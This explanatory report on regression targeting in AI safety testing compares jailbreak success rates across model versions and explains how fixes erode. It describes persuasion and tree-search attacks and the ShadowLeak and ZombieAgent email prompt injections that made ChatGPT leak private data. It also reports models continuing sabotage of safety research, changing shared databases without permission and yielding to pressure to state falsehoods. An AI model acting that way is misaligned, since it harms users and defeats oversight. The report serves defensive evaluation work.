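# Regression targeting in AI safety evaluations

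## What is regression targeting, and why not retest everything?

Regression targeting is a way of deciding which safety tests to repeat first when an AI system changes. Testers keep a record of the attacks that have worked against the system, what its developer did to stop them, and whether any of them later worked again. After a change, such as a new model version or a rewritten filter, they use that record to choose what to test first. The idea comes from software engineering, where new changes have long undone earlier fixes.

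OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote servers, provides a well-documented example. In 2006 Mark Dowd reported a flaw in how the server handled visitors who connected but did not log in before a time limit. When time ran out, the server interrupted its current work to run a clean-up routine, which called functions that are unsafe to run in the middle of other work. An attacker with lucky timing could crash the server and possibly run code on it. The developers fixed the flaw that year, but a revision of the program's logging code accidentally removed the fix in October 2020, according to *CVE-2024-6387 openssh* (Benatto, 2024), a bug report that includes the discoverers' technical summary. In *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, Miller (2025), the OpenSSH developer responsible, explained that two lines were lost from a change of roughly 500 lines during a manual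 merge. The project reviews nearly all substantial changes before accepting them, but it does not review them again after the merge.

The flaw then went unnoticed for nearly four years. Qualys, the security company that found it, estimated in *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) that over 14 million internet-facing servers were potentially vulnerable. OpenSSH (2024) rated the flaw as critical in its 1 July release notes for the repaired version, because it could give an attacker full control of the machine.

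Engineers call a loss of this kind a regression. Regression testing means rerunning previously passed tests after a change to the software. Usually, whoever fixes a bug also writes a test that exposes it, and the team reruns that test after later changes. Replaying the OpenSSH attack would have been a poor test because the attack took six to eight hours on average, even in the laboratory. Checking that the clean-up routine still avoided the unsafe functions would have been far quicker. Ordinary software often allows such shortcuts because people can read the fix, but with a language model they usually have to run the attack.

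### The basic terms

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as answering questions or writing code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as numbers that training repeatedly adjusts and that help determine the output for a given input. The input is called a prompt.

A guardrail is any layer meant to stop harmful behaviour. Safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses certain requests. A classifier, often a smaller model, screens the model's inputs or outputs. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's conversation. Limits on tools and access restrict what an agent (a system that can take actions such as running code or sending email) can do. Developers increasingly stack these layers so that if one fails,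 another can still prevent the harm, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. This complicates regression testing, because any one of the layers may be the reason an attack fails today, and a change to that layer alone can make the attack work again.

Red teaming is the deliberate search for such failures by people or programs acting as attackers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the guardrails and draws out harmful content. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the system reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. A finding is a written record of a case in which testers got a system to do something its developer meant to prevent.

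A person or, in large campaigns, usually another model must judge whether a response is harmful, and judges differ a great deal. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models and sent every apparent success to five judge models from different vendors. Across the same 6,840 attempts, the share rated harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, depending on the judge. Franco counted an attempt as a success only when at least four of the five judges rated it harmful.

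The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. It means little unless the tester states what counted as an attempt. In Franco's study, one attempt could be a single disguised request or a whole search in which an attacking model tried a prompt, read the reply and tried again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing. Their warning applies equally to comparisons between two versions of one system.

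### Three facts about a finding

Regression targeting draws on three facts about each finding:

- **Past success:** whether the attack worked, and how often.
- **Mitigation status:** what testers know about the fix. There may be none, the developer may have deployed one that nobody has tested, or testers may have confirmed it, either against the original attack alone or against variants too. (A variant is a reworded or adapted attack on the same weakness.)
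- **Resurfacing:** whether the finding returned after testers had confirmed the fix.

In a hypothetical example, testers find that a fictional framing gets an assistant to help with fraud in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer adds safety training, and a replay (the same attack, run again unchanged) now succeeds in none of 100. This confirms the fix against the original attack, though nobody has tried a variant. Two versions later, the replay succeeds in 15 of 100, so the finding has resurfaced. If the developer had shipped the training without running the replay, those 15 successes would be much harder to interpret, because the fix might never have worked. "Regression" is a broader term that covers any loss of safety performance after a change, including failures that no tester had seen before.

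### What a full retest would cost

The obvious alternative is to keep every finding as a test and rerun all of them after every change. A rough illustration, with invented quantities, gives a sense of the bill. Suppose a developer has 2,000 findings on record and runs each of them 300 times. That many repeats is less extravagant than it sounds: if an attack works once in a hundred tries, 300 runs give about a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Suppose also that the model ships in five configurations, with different system prompts, classifiers or tools. Then

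2,000 findings × 300 runs × 5 configurations = 3,000,000 runs,

and at 2 cents a run the retest costs $60,000 before anyone has judged a single response.

The figure of 2 cents per run is consistent with the prices that *TraceBench* (2026) lists for Claude Opus 4.6, which are $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $25 per million of output. At those prices, a run with 1,000 tokens of input and 600 of output costs 2 cents. With a much cheaper model, MiniMax M2.7, the same run costs about a tenth of a cent at list prices, and the full retest costs about $3,000. Testers can't switch to the cheaper model, though, because they have to test the one that users will get. A developer running its own model would pay for computing time and probably spend less than the list price.

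Using a model to judge the responses adds to the cost. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), in estimating the cost of reproducing a large collection of evaluation results, assumes that a judge model adds 60% to the tokens used. If those tokens cost the same as the others, the $60,000 becomes $96,000. How often a team retests matters even more, because guardrails can change much more often than models do. A team that changed something every week and retested everything each time would spend about $3.1 million a year, not including judging.

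The main problem with retesting everything is that the number of runs multiplies, in real evaluations as well as invented ones. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, starts from 213 scenarios. Five trials of each, plus three trials of 90 scenarios under each of three kinds of disturbance, make 1,875 conversations per model. At four to five minutes each, that is more than 120 hours of conversation.

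Agents also make each run more expensive, since one task can take many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026), using a public leaderboard of measured costs, reports that one pass over a single software-engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. If replaying a recorded attack on an agent cost even a dollar, the 3 million runs above would cost $3 million. Franco abandoned one attack campaign against the model Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

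A large developer can afford to spend $60,000 on full retesting, and that may well be the right choice before a major release of a chat model. The case for targeting is stronger for small teams, for agents and for frequent changes. Targeting can also help teams with plenty of money, because replaying everything leaves less time and computing power to look for attacks that nobody has recorded yet, and because finding a serious failure is more useful on the first day of testing than on the last.

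### How AI differs from ordinary software

Retesting everything is expensive for software engineers too, but they have a good way to reduce the expense. Their tools can log which lines of code each test executes, so when a programmer edits a function, the team reruns the tests that execute it and can often skip the rest. Engineers can also trace a regression to its source afterward, as they did with the OpenSSH regression, which came from one change and two missing lines.

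Changes to a model's weights can't be traced this way. Further training can shift a great many weights at once, and the same weights help answer very different prompts. A developer who trains a model to write better code can't tell from the new weights which refusals have weakened. Bengio and colleagues note that how and why general-purpose models behave as they do is often hard to predict, even for the people who build them. Other parts of the system are easier to inspect. A limit on which files an agent may open is ordinary code, and anyone can read an edited system prompt, although reading it doesn't settle how the model will respond. To judge what a change to the model itself has put at risk, testers need other clues, and past findings are one of the few they have. This is the main argument for regression targeting, but it depends on whether past findings are informative, which is an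 empirical question.

Outputs also vary from run to run. A model usually picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so it may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, even though nothing has changed. Some tests of ordinary programs vary too (the OpenSSH attack itself depended on timing), but engineers treat them as exceptions, whereas variation is normal for language models. Testers therefore need many runs to estimate how often a model passes a test. They also can't compare each output with a stored correct one, as they might with a calculator. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes comparing each new configuration with earlier baselines to find broken constraints, such as weakened refusals or leaks of sensitive data, while ignoring differences in wording.

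Unlike ordinary bugs, attackers also adapt to fixes. Security software has adversaries too, but when the OpenSSH developers made the unsafe function safe, they blocked every attack that relied on it. Safety training, by contrast, may teach a model to refuse one phrasing of a request without teaching it to refuse similar ones.

In Franco's results for the model Opus 4.8, six fixed disguises, which did not respond to the model's replies, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%). An adaptive search, which revised its prompts based on the model's replies, succeeded in 667 of 7,826 (8.5%). The denominators differ because every harmful request went through six disguises but only one search. Even if all 80 successes fell on different requests, the disguises succeeded on only about 1% of requests. Part of the remaining gap reflects effort, since a search gets several tries where a disguise gets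 one. Still, a tester who replayed only the fixed disguises would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attack. A replay that fails is good evidence about the recorded attack but much weaker evidence about the underlying weakness, which is why mitigation status distinguishes a fix that has withstood variants from one that has withstood only the original attack.

### Selecting, ordering and searching

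Testers with a limited budget have to make three choices that are easy to confuse. Selecting means deciding which tests to run from the regression suite (the stored set of tests made from past findings). Ordering means deciding which tests to run first, so that serious failures turn up early even if the whole suite runs in the end. Searching means looking for attacks that are not in the suite.

A mistake in selection is worse than a mistake in ordering, because a bad order only delays finding a regression, while leaving out the relevant test means missing it. The developer also has to choose how many runs to give each finding. A tenth of the budget in the illustration above is $6,000, which would buy 300,000 runs. Across all five configurations, that would cover either 200 findings at the full 300 runs each or all 2,000 findings at 30 runs each. With 30 runs in any one configuration, the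 developer would have about a 75% chance of missing an attack that works once in a hundred tries. With 300 runs, the developer would probably catch that attack, provided it was among the 200 selected. Past success, mitigation status and resurfacing can help decide which 200 to select, and several methods exist for using such facts to rank findings.

Regression targeting does not replace the search for new attacks. Past findings can suggest where to start, and trying variants of them is already a modest kind of search, but no regression suite contains an attack that nobody has thought of. Even red teaming, which is meant to find such attacks, cannot guarantee that a system has no weaknesses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it can only prove that a weakness exists, and advises treating its results as a snapshot under particular conditions. A clean run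 of the regression suite supports an even narrower claim, that the recorded attacks chosen for retesting did not work this time.

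## How often do new versions lose ground on safety?

New versions of a system fairly often become less safe in some respects, and regression targeting would not be worthwhile otherwise. The published studies don't yield a single rate, because each covers a limited set of models and counts successes differently. When researchers break down their results by type of harm, they usually find that a new version has improved on some types and worsened on others.

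### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

The most detailed comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fable 5.1 is a point release, a minor update to an existing version. The same five judges ruled on the results for all three models, and four had to agree.

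Franco used two kinds of attack on all three models, each once per request, for 15,652 attempts per model. In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model rewrites the request persuasively and sends it once. Tree search, the adaptive attack, revises its prompts based on the replies.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
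| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, child-safety requests only | 18.6% | 10.17% | 5.49% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5 was much safer than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less safe than either. Persuasion accounts for about two-thirds of the additional successful attacks on Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5. It worked 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. Over the same update, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell by nearly half. Franco had identified child safety as the most serious weakness in the earlier round of testing, so a tester who rechecked only that weakness would have concluded that Fable 5.1 was an improvement.

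The losses also varied by type of request. Persuasion's success rate rose from 0.5% to 15.7% on requests about crime and economic harm, but only from 0% to 1.2% on cybersecurity. The worst result in the study was on requests about psychological manipulation, where the two attacks together succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 45.6% of attempts. Opus 4.8 had different weak points. It failed in 21.9% of attempts on requests to develop software exploits, where neither Fable model failed at all.

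The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than the improvement before it. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round with the same attacking model, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker. A better attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco replies that a better attacker should raise success rates fairly evenly across attack types and should not make child-safety attacks fail more often. This argument has some merit, but it relies on a claim that the tree-search gap is exactly zero once unanswered attempts are excluded, while the rates in the study's own table are 9.74% and 12.07%. The newer attacker might also be better at persuasion.

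The child-safety gain raises a separate doubt, because for tree search Franco also changed the model that scored replies during the attack. The five judges saw only the attempts that the scorer had flagged, and they confirmed 93.8% of these for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The higher rate may mean that the new scorer was stricter and missed more real successes, which would make the gain smaller than it looks. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker and scorer would help settle both questions, but Franco has not done so. Franco concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. That seems right for persuasion, where the scorer stayed the same and the gap is very large.

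The strictness of the judging matters less for this comparison. Fable 5 was the safest however many of the five judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swapped places when one or two votes were enough.

The three models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty response can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will score well. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, and only somewhat better on Fable 5.1. The gap in persuasion barely changed. Franco therefore reads the persuasion result as a real regression and the tree-search result as largely due to reply rates.

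If a new version gives fewer empty responses, users and people whom an attack might hurt can still be less safe, because a request that gets no answer does no harm, whatever stopped it. Franco doesn't explain the empty responses, but classifiers may account for some of them. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) that it adjusted the model's cybersecurity safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Such changes are often reasonable, since blocking harmless requests makes a model less useful, but they can also let more harmful requests through.

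### Comparisons across developers

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared models from four developers with their successors, using the same 726 attack prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote the prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Human raters who did not know which model had written each response gave 82,256 ratings.

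Attacks succeeded more often against the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models and less often against the newer ones from Mistral (Pixtral) and Alibaba (Qwen). The size of these changes is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It lists success rates of 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text alone for GPT-4o, and 27.4% and 26.2% for GPT-5. Those rates imply a rise of about 20 percentage points, but the paper also reports an overall rise of 8% and a fall of 4% for text. For Claude, the listed rates go from under 3% to between 19% and 20%, but the stated rise is 10%. The figures consistently show an overall rise for both families, but little else in them is reliable. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12 between the two phases as the group changed, which could have shifted the rates a little.

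The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright substantially less often than their predecessors. Ford and colleagues rated an outright refusal as not at all harmful, so a model that refuses less has more chances to write something raters mark as harmful. The Claude models still had the highest refusal rates in both phases, and the researchers attribute much of these models' good results to this. Fewer refusals don't always lead to more harm. Pixtral Large refused slightly less often than Pixtral 12B, yet attacks on it succeeded less often.

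Between January and May 2025, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 attacks that ordinary users had shared in online communities such as Discord and Reddit (*PrompTrend*, 2025). They altered each one in 71 ways and tried the results on nine models. In the Claude family, the attacks' success rate rose from 0.9% for Claude Haiku and 1.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to between 3.7% and 4.1% for the two Claude 4 models. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 1.9% for GPT-4o to 0.6% for GPT-4.5.

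Every model faced the same attacks, so differences in the attacks can't explain the pattern. The judging might explain some of it. Gasmi and colleagues classed 44.9% of all responses, and 59.0% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, as neutral, meaning neither a clear refusal nor full compliance. With so many borderline responses, a slightly different definition of success could change a 4% rate substantially. All nine models are also old, so the study is better evidence that a model family can get worse over several releases than a guide to any model in use today.

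The two studies seem to disagree about OpenAI, but both could be right because they compared GPT-4o with different successors and used different attacks. They agree about Claude, and Franco's results for Fable 5.1 are a later example of the same pattern, although the change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 was in the opposite direction.

### Regressions that developers report themselves

Developers detect some losses before release and publish them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a security centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners. Simula lists three safety regressions, in sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and conversations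 about self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives some support for all three, but its results are more mixed than Simula's summary suggests.

Simula reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers gave the model research tasks and found no attempts at sabotage when it started from scratch. When they gave it records of work in which sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and 1% for Opus 4.8. The sevenfold increase therefore applies only once misbehaviour is under way. The institute noted that a model may never meet such a situation in actual use, but still considered the increase noteworthy because a model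 that drifts into misbehaviour might then persist in it.

Whether Mythos 5 resisted prompt injection better than earlier models depended on the test. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a benchmark of attacks that had already worked against several models. Given 100 attempts, an attacker had a 4.8% chance of success against Mythos 5, down from 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. When the models operated a web browser without added safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% for Mythos Preview and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With the safeguards Anthropic had deployed at the time, the rates were 6.5% for Mythos 5, 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Those safeguards therefore protected Mythos 5 much less well than Opus 4.8, although the two models were about equally vulnerable without them. Anthropic then built updated safeguards that stopped every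 attack on Mythos 5 in the 129 test scenarios, and planned to deploy them.

The self-harm result depends on whether the model is tested with a system prompt. In longer conversations without one, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are 14 and 13 points, so the scores alone don't prove a decline, but Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and also judged the new model slightly weaker overall. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chat app, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. People using the app therefore got a safer product, but companies building on the model without similar instructions may have got a less safe one. A later edit to the app's system prompt could also expose the weakness there.

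Simula also objects that Anthropic reports these regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. This is partly fair. Anthropic's executive summary does mention the self-harm regression, but on prompt injection it describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and highlights the favourable benchmark. Only the detailed results include the finding that browser attacks on the unprotected model succeeded five times as often as against Mythos Preview.

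The card lists other losses that are not in Simula's summary. One involves the same trade-off as the fall in refusals above. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests and 61 sensitive but legitimate ones ten times each. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious ones, down from 95.41% for Mythos Preview, and helped with 99.64% of the legitimate ones, up from 91.12%. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 took destructive actions during coding work more often than Opus 4.8, such as changing shared databases without permission. That test deliberately restarted the models from moments where an earlier model had gone wrong, so the increase is weak evidence of how often users would see such behaviour.

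Anthropic's own tests give some support to Franco's finding on Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it handled longer conversations about as well as Mythos 5. Those tests did not use Franco's attacking model, so they are some independent evidence that the underlying model changed. They don't confirm an 18-fold increase in successful persuasion. Anthropic also found that the model was its most robust yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

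The autumn 2026 releases continue the mixed pattern, with one large improvement. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that the chance of a successful prompt injection within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 also refused more harmful coding requests and helped with more legitimate ones, so a developer can sometimes improve safety and helpfulness together. The losses were smaller. Sonnet 5.5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5 to pressure to say something it believed was false. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to 95.64% of risky requests about disordered eating, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5, but in the chat app the gap was smaller and within the margin of error.

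Refusals on Anthropic's harmful coding test may also be declining, though more slowly. In the summaries, the refusal rate is 88.5% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.0% for Opus 5.5, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8 in the June card. The test design looks the same, with 61 malicious requests run ten times each, but Anthropic updates its tests and automated graders between cards, so the figures may not be comparable. Someone would have to run all the models through the same version of the test to know whether refusals have declined this much.

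Simula reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, though its summary doesn't list them, and considers the problem common among the leading developers. It also found that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare with competitors' and on test questions leaking into training data. A company that publishes more results will tend to reveal more losses, even if its models are no worse, so the number of regressions companies admit is a poor basis for ranking them.

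### Evidence that newer models are safer

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. They put 60 malicious questions through 11 published attack methods and tried them on 12 models, four Llama and eight GPT. They counted an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the original question. Their automated judge agreed with human labels on about 95% of 330 difficult responses.

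This is good evidence, and the strict judging strengthens it, because weaker judges often count a willing but useless reply as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues note that small models sometimes look safe only because they can't follow a complicated attack. That is unlikely to explain the overall trend, because newer models are usually better at following instructions, which should make them easier to attack this way. The study has two important limits. It includes no Claude models, the family in which the other studies found the clearest losses, and its attack methods were already public, so developers of the later models could have trained against them.

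Real conversations also provide some evidence of progress. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million conversations between people and chatbots for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They tracked changes over time in one collection, WildChat, whose dates covered a long enough period. Users' messages stayed about equally toxic, but the chatbots' replies became less toxic.

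The improvement came in a single step in June 2023. Cliff's delta was −0.217, which means that a randomly chosen later reply was less toxic than an earlier one more often than the reverse, by about 22 percentage points. Toxicity rose slightly in the last month (0.125), but the researchers consider that increase too small to matter. They attribute both changes to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gain is real, but it is one improvement in models that are now very old. Toxicity is also a poor measure of dangerous help, because polite, accurate instructions for committing fraud would probably score as harmless.

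### How both can be true

An overall attack success rate can hide opposite changes in particular categories. Franco used the same attacker on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the overall rate fell by more than half from the first to the second. But tree search's success rate on requests about information and politics rose from 5.4% to 7.3%, and Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models on misinformation, with a rate of 21.7% across the two attacks. With Fable 5.1, the overall rate got worse while child safety apparently improved.

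The choice of attacks matters just as much. Developers can train a model to resist attacks they know about, so fixed sets of old attacks tend to show progress. Franco's fixed disguises, for example, almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and worked even less often on Fable 5 (0.04% of attempts). Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security. Its Mythos 5 had the company's best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark of established attacks, but did far worse than Mythos Preview in the browser test, which Anthropic had updated with stronger attacks as earlier models became able to resist the old ones.

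Still, an old technique can start working again. The persuasion method that did so well against Fable 5.1 dates from 2024 and had almost stopped working on Fable 5. But Franco had an attacking model write the persuasive prompts for each round, so we can't tell from the study whether replaying the Fable 5 prompts would have revealed the decline.

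## How can a fix stop working without anyone noticing?

A fix is usually in one layer of a system, such as the model's weights, a classifier or the system prompt. It can fail when someone changes that layer or another layer it depends on. Sometimes the fix never covered the whole weakness. Any of these could explain why persuasion worked so much better against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and outsiders can't tell which. The causes are easier to see when researchers made the change themselves or the developer explained it.

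### Further training weakens refusals

Developers and their customers often keep training a model after its safety training, for example to improve its maths or its answers to medical questions. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken refusals even when every new training example is harmless.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute part of the problem to stock phrases. They gave two models 1,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then compared how the replies began. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions but in over 20% of replies to harmful ones. One Llama model began half of its replies to harmful instructions with the same phrase. They describe such refusals as outliers in the model's behaviour, because the model attaches one sentence to thousands of different requests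 and the sentence has little connection to their content. A habit like this is easy to learn and to overwrite.

To test the idea, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and separately with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, so learning to refuse looked much like memorising an arbitrary sentence. They also measured the size of the gradient at the model's output layer, which indicates how strongly training on each kind of reply pushes that layer to change. It was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the arbitrary sentence, and 7.3 for replies written to suit each request.

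They then gave three models safety training, followed by training on 10,000 harmless examples. In the safety training, some copies learned stock refusals, and others learned to explain what was wrong with each request. The table shows the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge model rated at least 3 on a five-point scale of harm.

| Model | Stock refusals: before | After | Explanations: before | After |
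|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models that had learned explanations ended up safer in all three cases, but they still lost a lot of their safety. The loss was clearly smaller only for Llama (about 26 percentage points instead of 38), and it was slightly larger for Qwen. Stock phrasing therefore seems to explain some of the fragility but leave much of it unexplained. More worrying for testers, a model can score almost perfectly and still lose its refusals easily. A Mistral model that learned safety by a different method, from pairs of better and worse replies, gave harmful replies to 0.06% of requests before the harmless training and to 75.4% afterward.

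Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked for the damage inside the model. Earlier research had linked refusal to a few directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A harmful prompt normally produces strong activity along those directions. In one fine-tuning run on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the match between that activity and the original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63 over 1,000 steps. The refusal directions themselves also shifted. The attack success rate rose gradually, from 7% at the start to 11% after 100 steps, 17% after 200 and 41% after 1,000, so a team making small updates might not see a dramatic change after any one of them.

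Training on harmless data also made the same model less safe. After training on school maths problems, it complied with 34% to 39% of requests on three sets of harmful prompts, and training on medical questions had about the same effect.

Besides observing a correlation, Asif and Amiri intervened in training by penalising changes to activations along the refusal directions. The attack success rate was 41% with no penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with a strong one, while the model's score on useful tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. This is fairly good evidence that damage to those directions causes the loss of safety. Some of the benefit could come from the penalty restraining training in general, although the small drop in the task score suggests that it didn't restrain training much.

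Both studies used small open models, and their harmless training included no safety examples, which a careful developer would probably add. The results are therefore more relevant to a company that customises somebody else's model and assumes that the original fixes still hold. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes similar risks from other kinds of update. For instance, merging several adapters (small sets of add-on weights) can invalidate the safety tests that each one passed alone. A patch that makes a model "unlearn" something may suppress the visible behaviour but still allow a reworded prompt to trigger it.

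### Fewer refusals expose hidden weaknesses

Some attacks fail because the model reacts to a harmless cue in the prompt rather than to the harmful request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how safety training can tie refusal to harmless cues that happen to appear in harmful training examples. The model then also refuses innocent requests that contain those cues, which annoys users and gives the developer a good reason to train the behavior away.

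Suppose a model refuses almost anything that mentions a bank password. Testers replay an old fraud attack, see a refusal and record the fix for that attack as confirmed. Customers then complain that the assistant won't help them reset their own passwords, so the developer trains it to refuse fewer requests about them. The fix now depends on the model having learned to recognise fraud, which the earlier replay didn't test.

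Mythos 5 was more helpful and less strict than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's coding tests, which fits this pattern. But many other things changed between the two models, and nobody has isolated the effect of the looser refusals. Greater helpfulness doesn't have to reduce strictness, since Haiku 5.5 improved on both.

### Classifiers and routing change

A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. The developer can change this threshold quickly without changing the model. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and says it can widen or narrow the margin. An attack that is blocked only because it falls inside the margin looks fixed, but it can work again when the margin is narrowed.

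Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology query, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it and cut blocked biology requests by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic reported no loss of safety and checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests, which leaves room for exceptions. Before August, an attack could fail merely because it was about biology, so a replay run then is weak evidence about the system that users have now.

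Routing can bring back weaknesses that a developer has fixed in the newer model. When one of these classifiers blocks a request to Fable, the system passes it to an older Claude model instead of returning an error. This keeps the newer model's dangerous knowledge from the user, but it also brings the older model's weaknesses back into use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in one prompt-injection test was really an attack on the fallback model, usually Opus 4.8. In a test of web browsing, 21 of the 29 successful attacks hit the fallback, though adding another safeguard stopped all the browser attacks. A developer could therefore fix a prompt injection in the new model and still leave users exposed to it whenever a classifier meant for biology or hacking sends their requests to the old one.

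Finally, a classifier offers no protection when it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the largest known example. Replaying old attacks through the public app would probably miss a gap like that, because the app can have its filters on while another route into the same model has them off.

### The same model runs differently

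The company that runs a model can change the model's behaviour without retraining it or editing a filter. For example, the company can compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but slightly alters every calculation. Some models are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each word. The company can save computing power by using even fewer.

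Most replies will hardly change, but requests are at risk if the model was already close to the line between refusing and answering. A fix that only just worked leaves an attack in that position. Researchers have measured an effect from running a mixture-of-experts model with fewer experts, and in another case a model's output changed overnight while its name stayed the same. A record that identifies the tested system only by its model name would not show either change.

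### The fix was too narrow

A developer can block the recorded attack but leave the underlying weakness open, as happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025. *ShadowLeak* (2025), from the security company Radware, describes an attack on people who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made ChatGPT pass private information to the attacker when it read the email, without the victim clicking on anything.

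Radware reported the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI told the company on 3 September that it had fixed it. To block attacks of this type, OpenAI had restricted one of the steps used to get the information out. On 26 September, 23 days after the notice of the fix, Radware reported a new attack, which it called ZombieAgent, that got the information out without violating the restriction. Radware also found that a second restriction, on how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, was incomplete, so an attacker could keep stealing information in later chats. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI fixed the new flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

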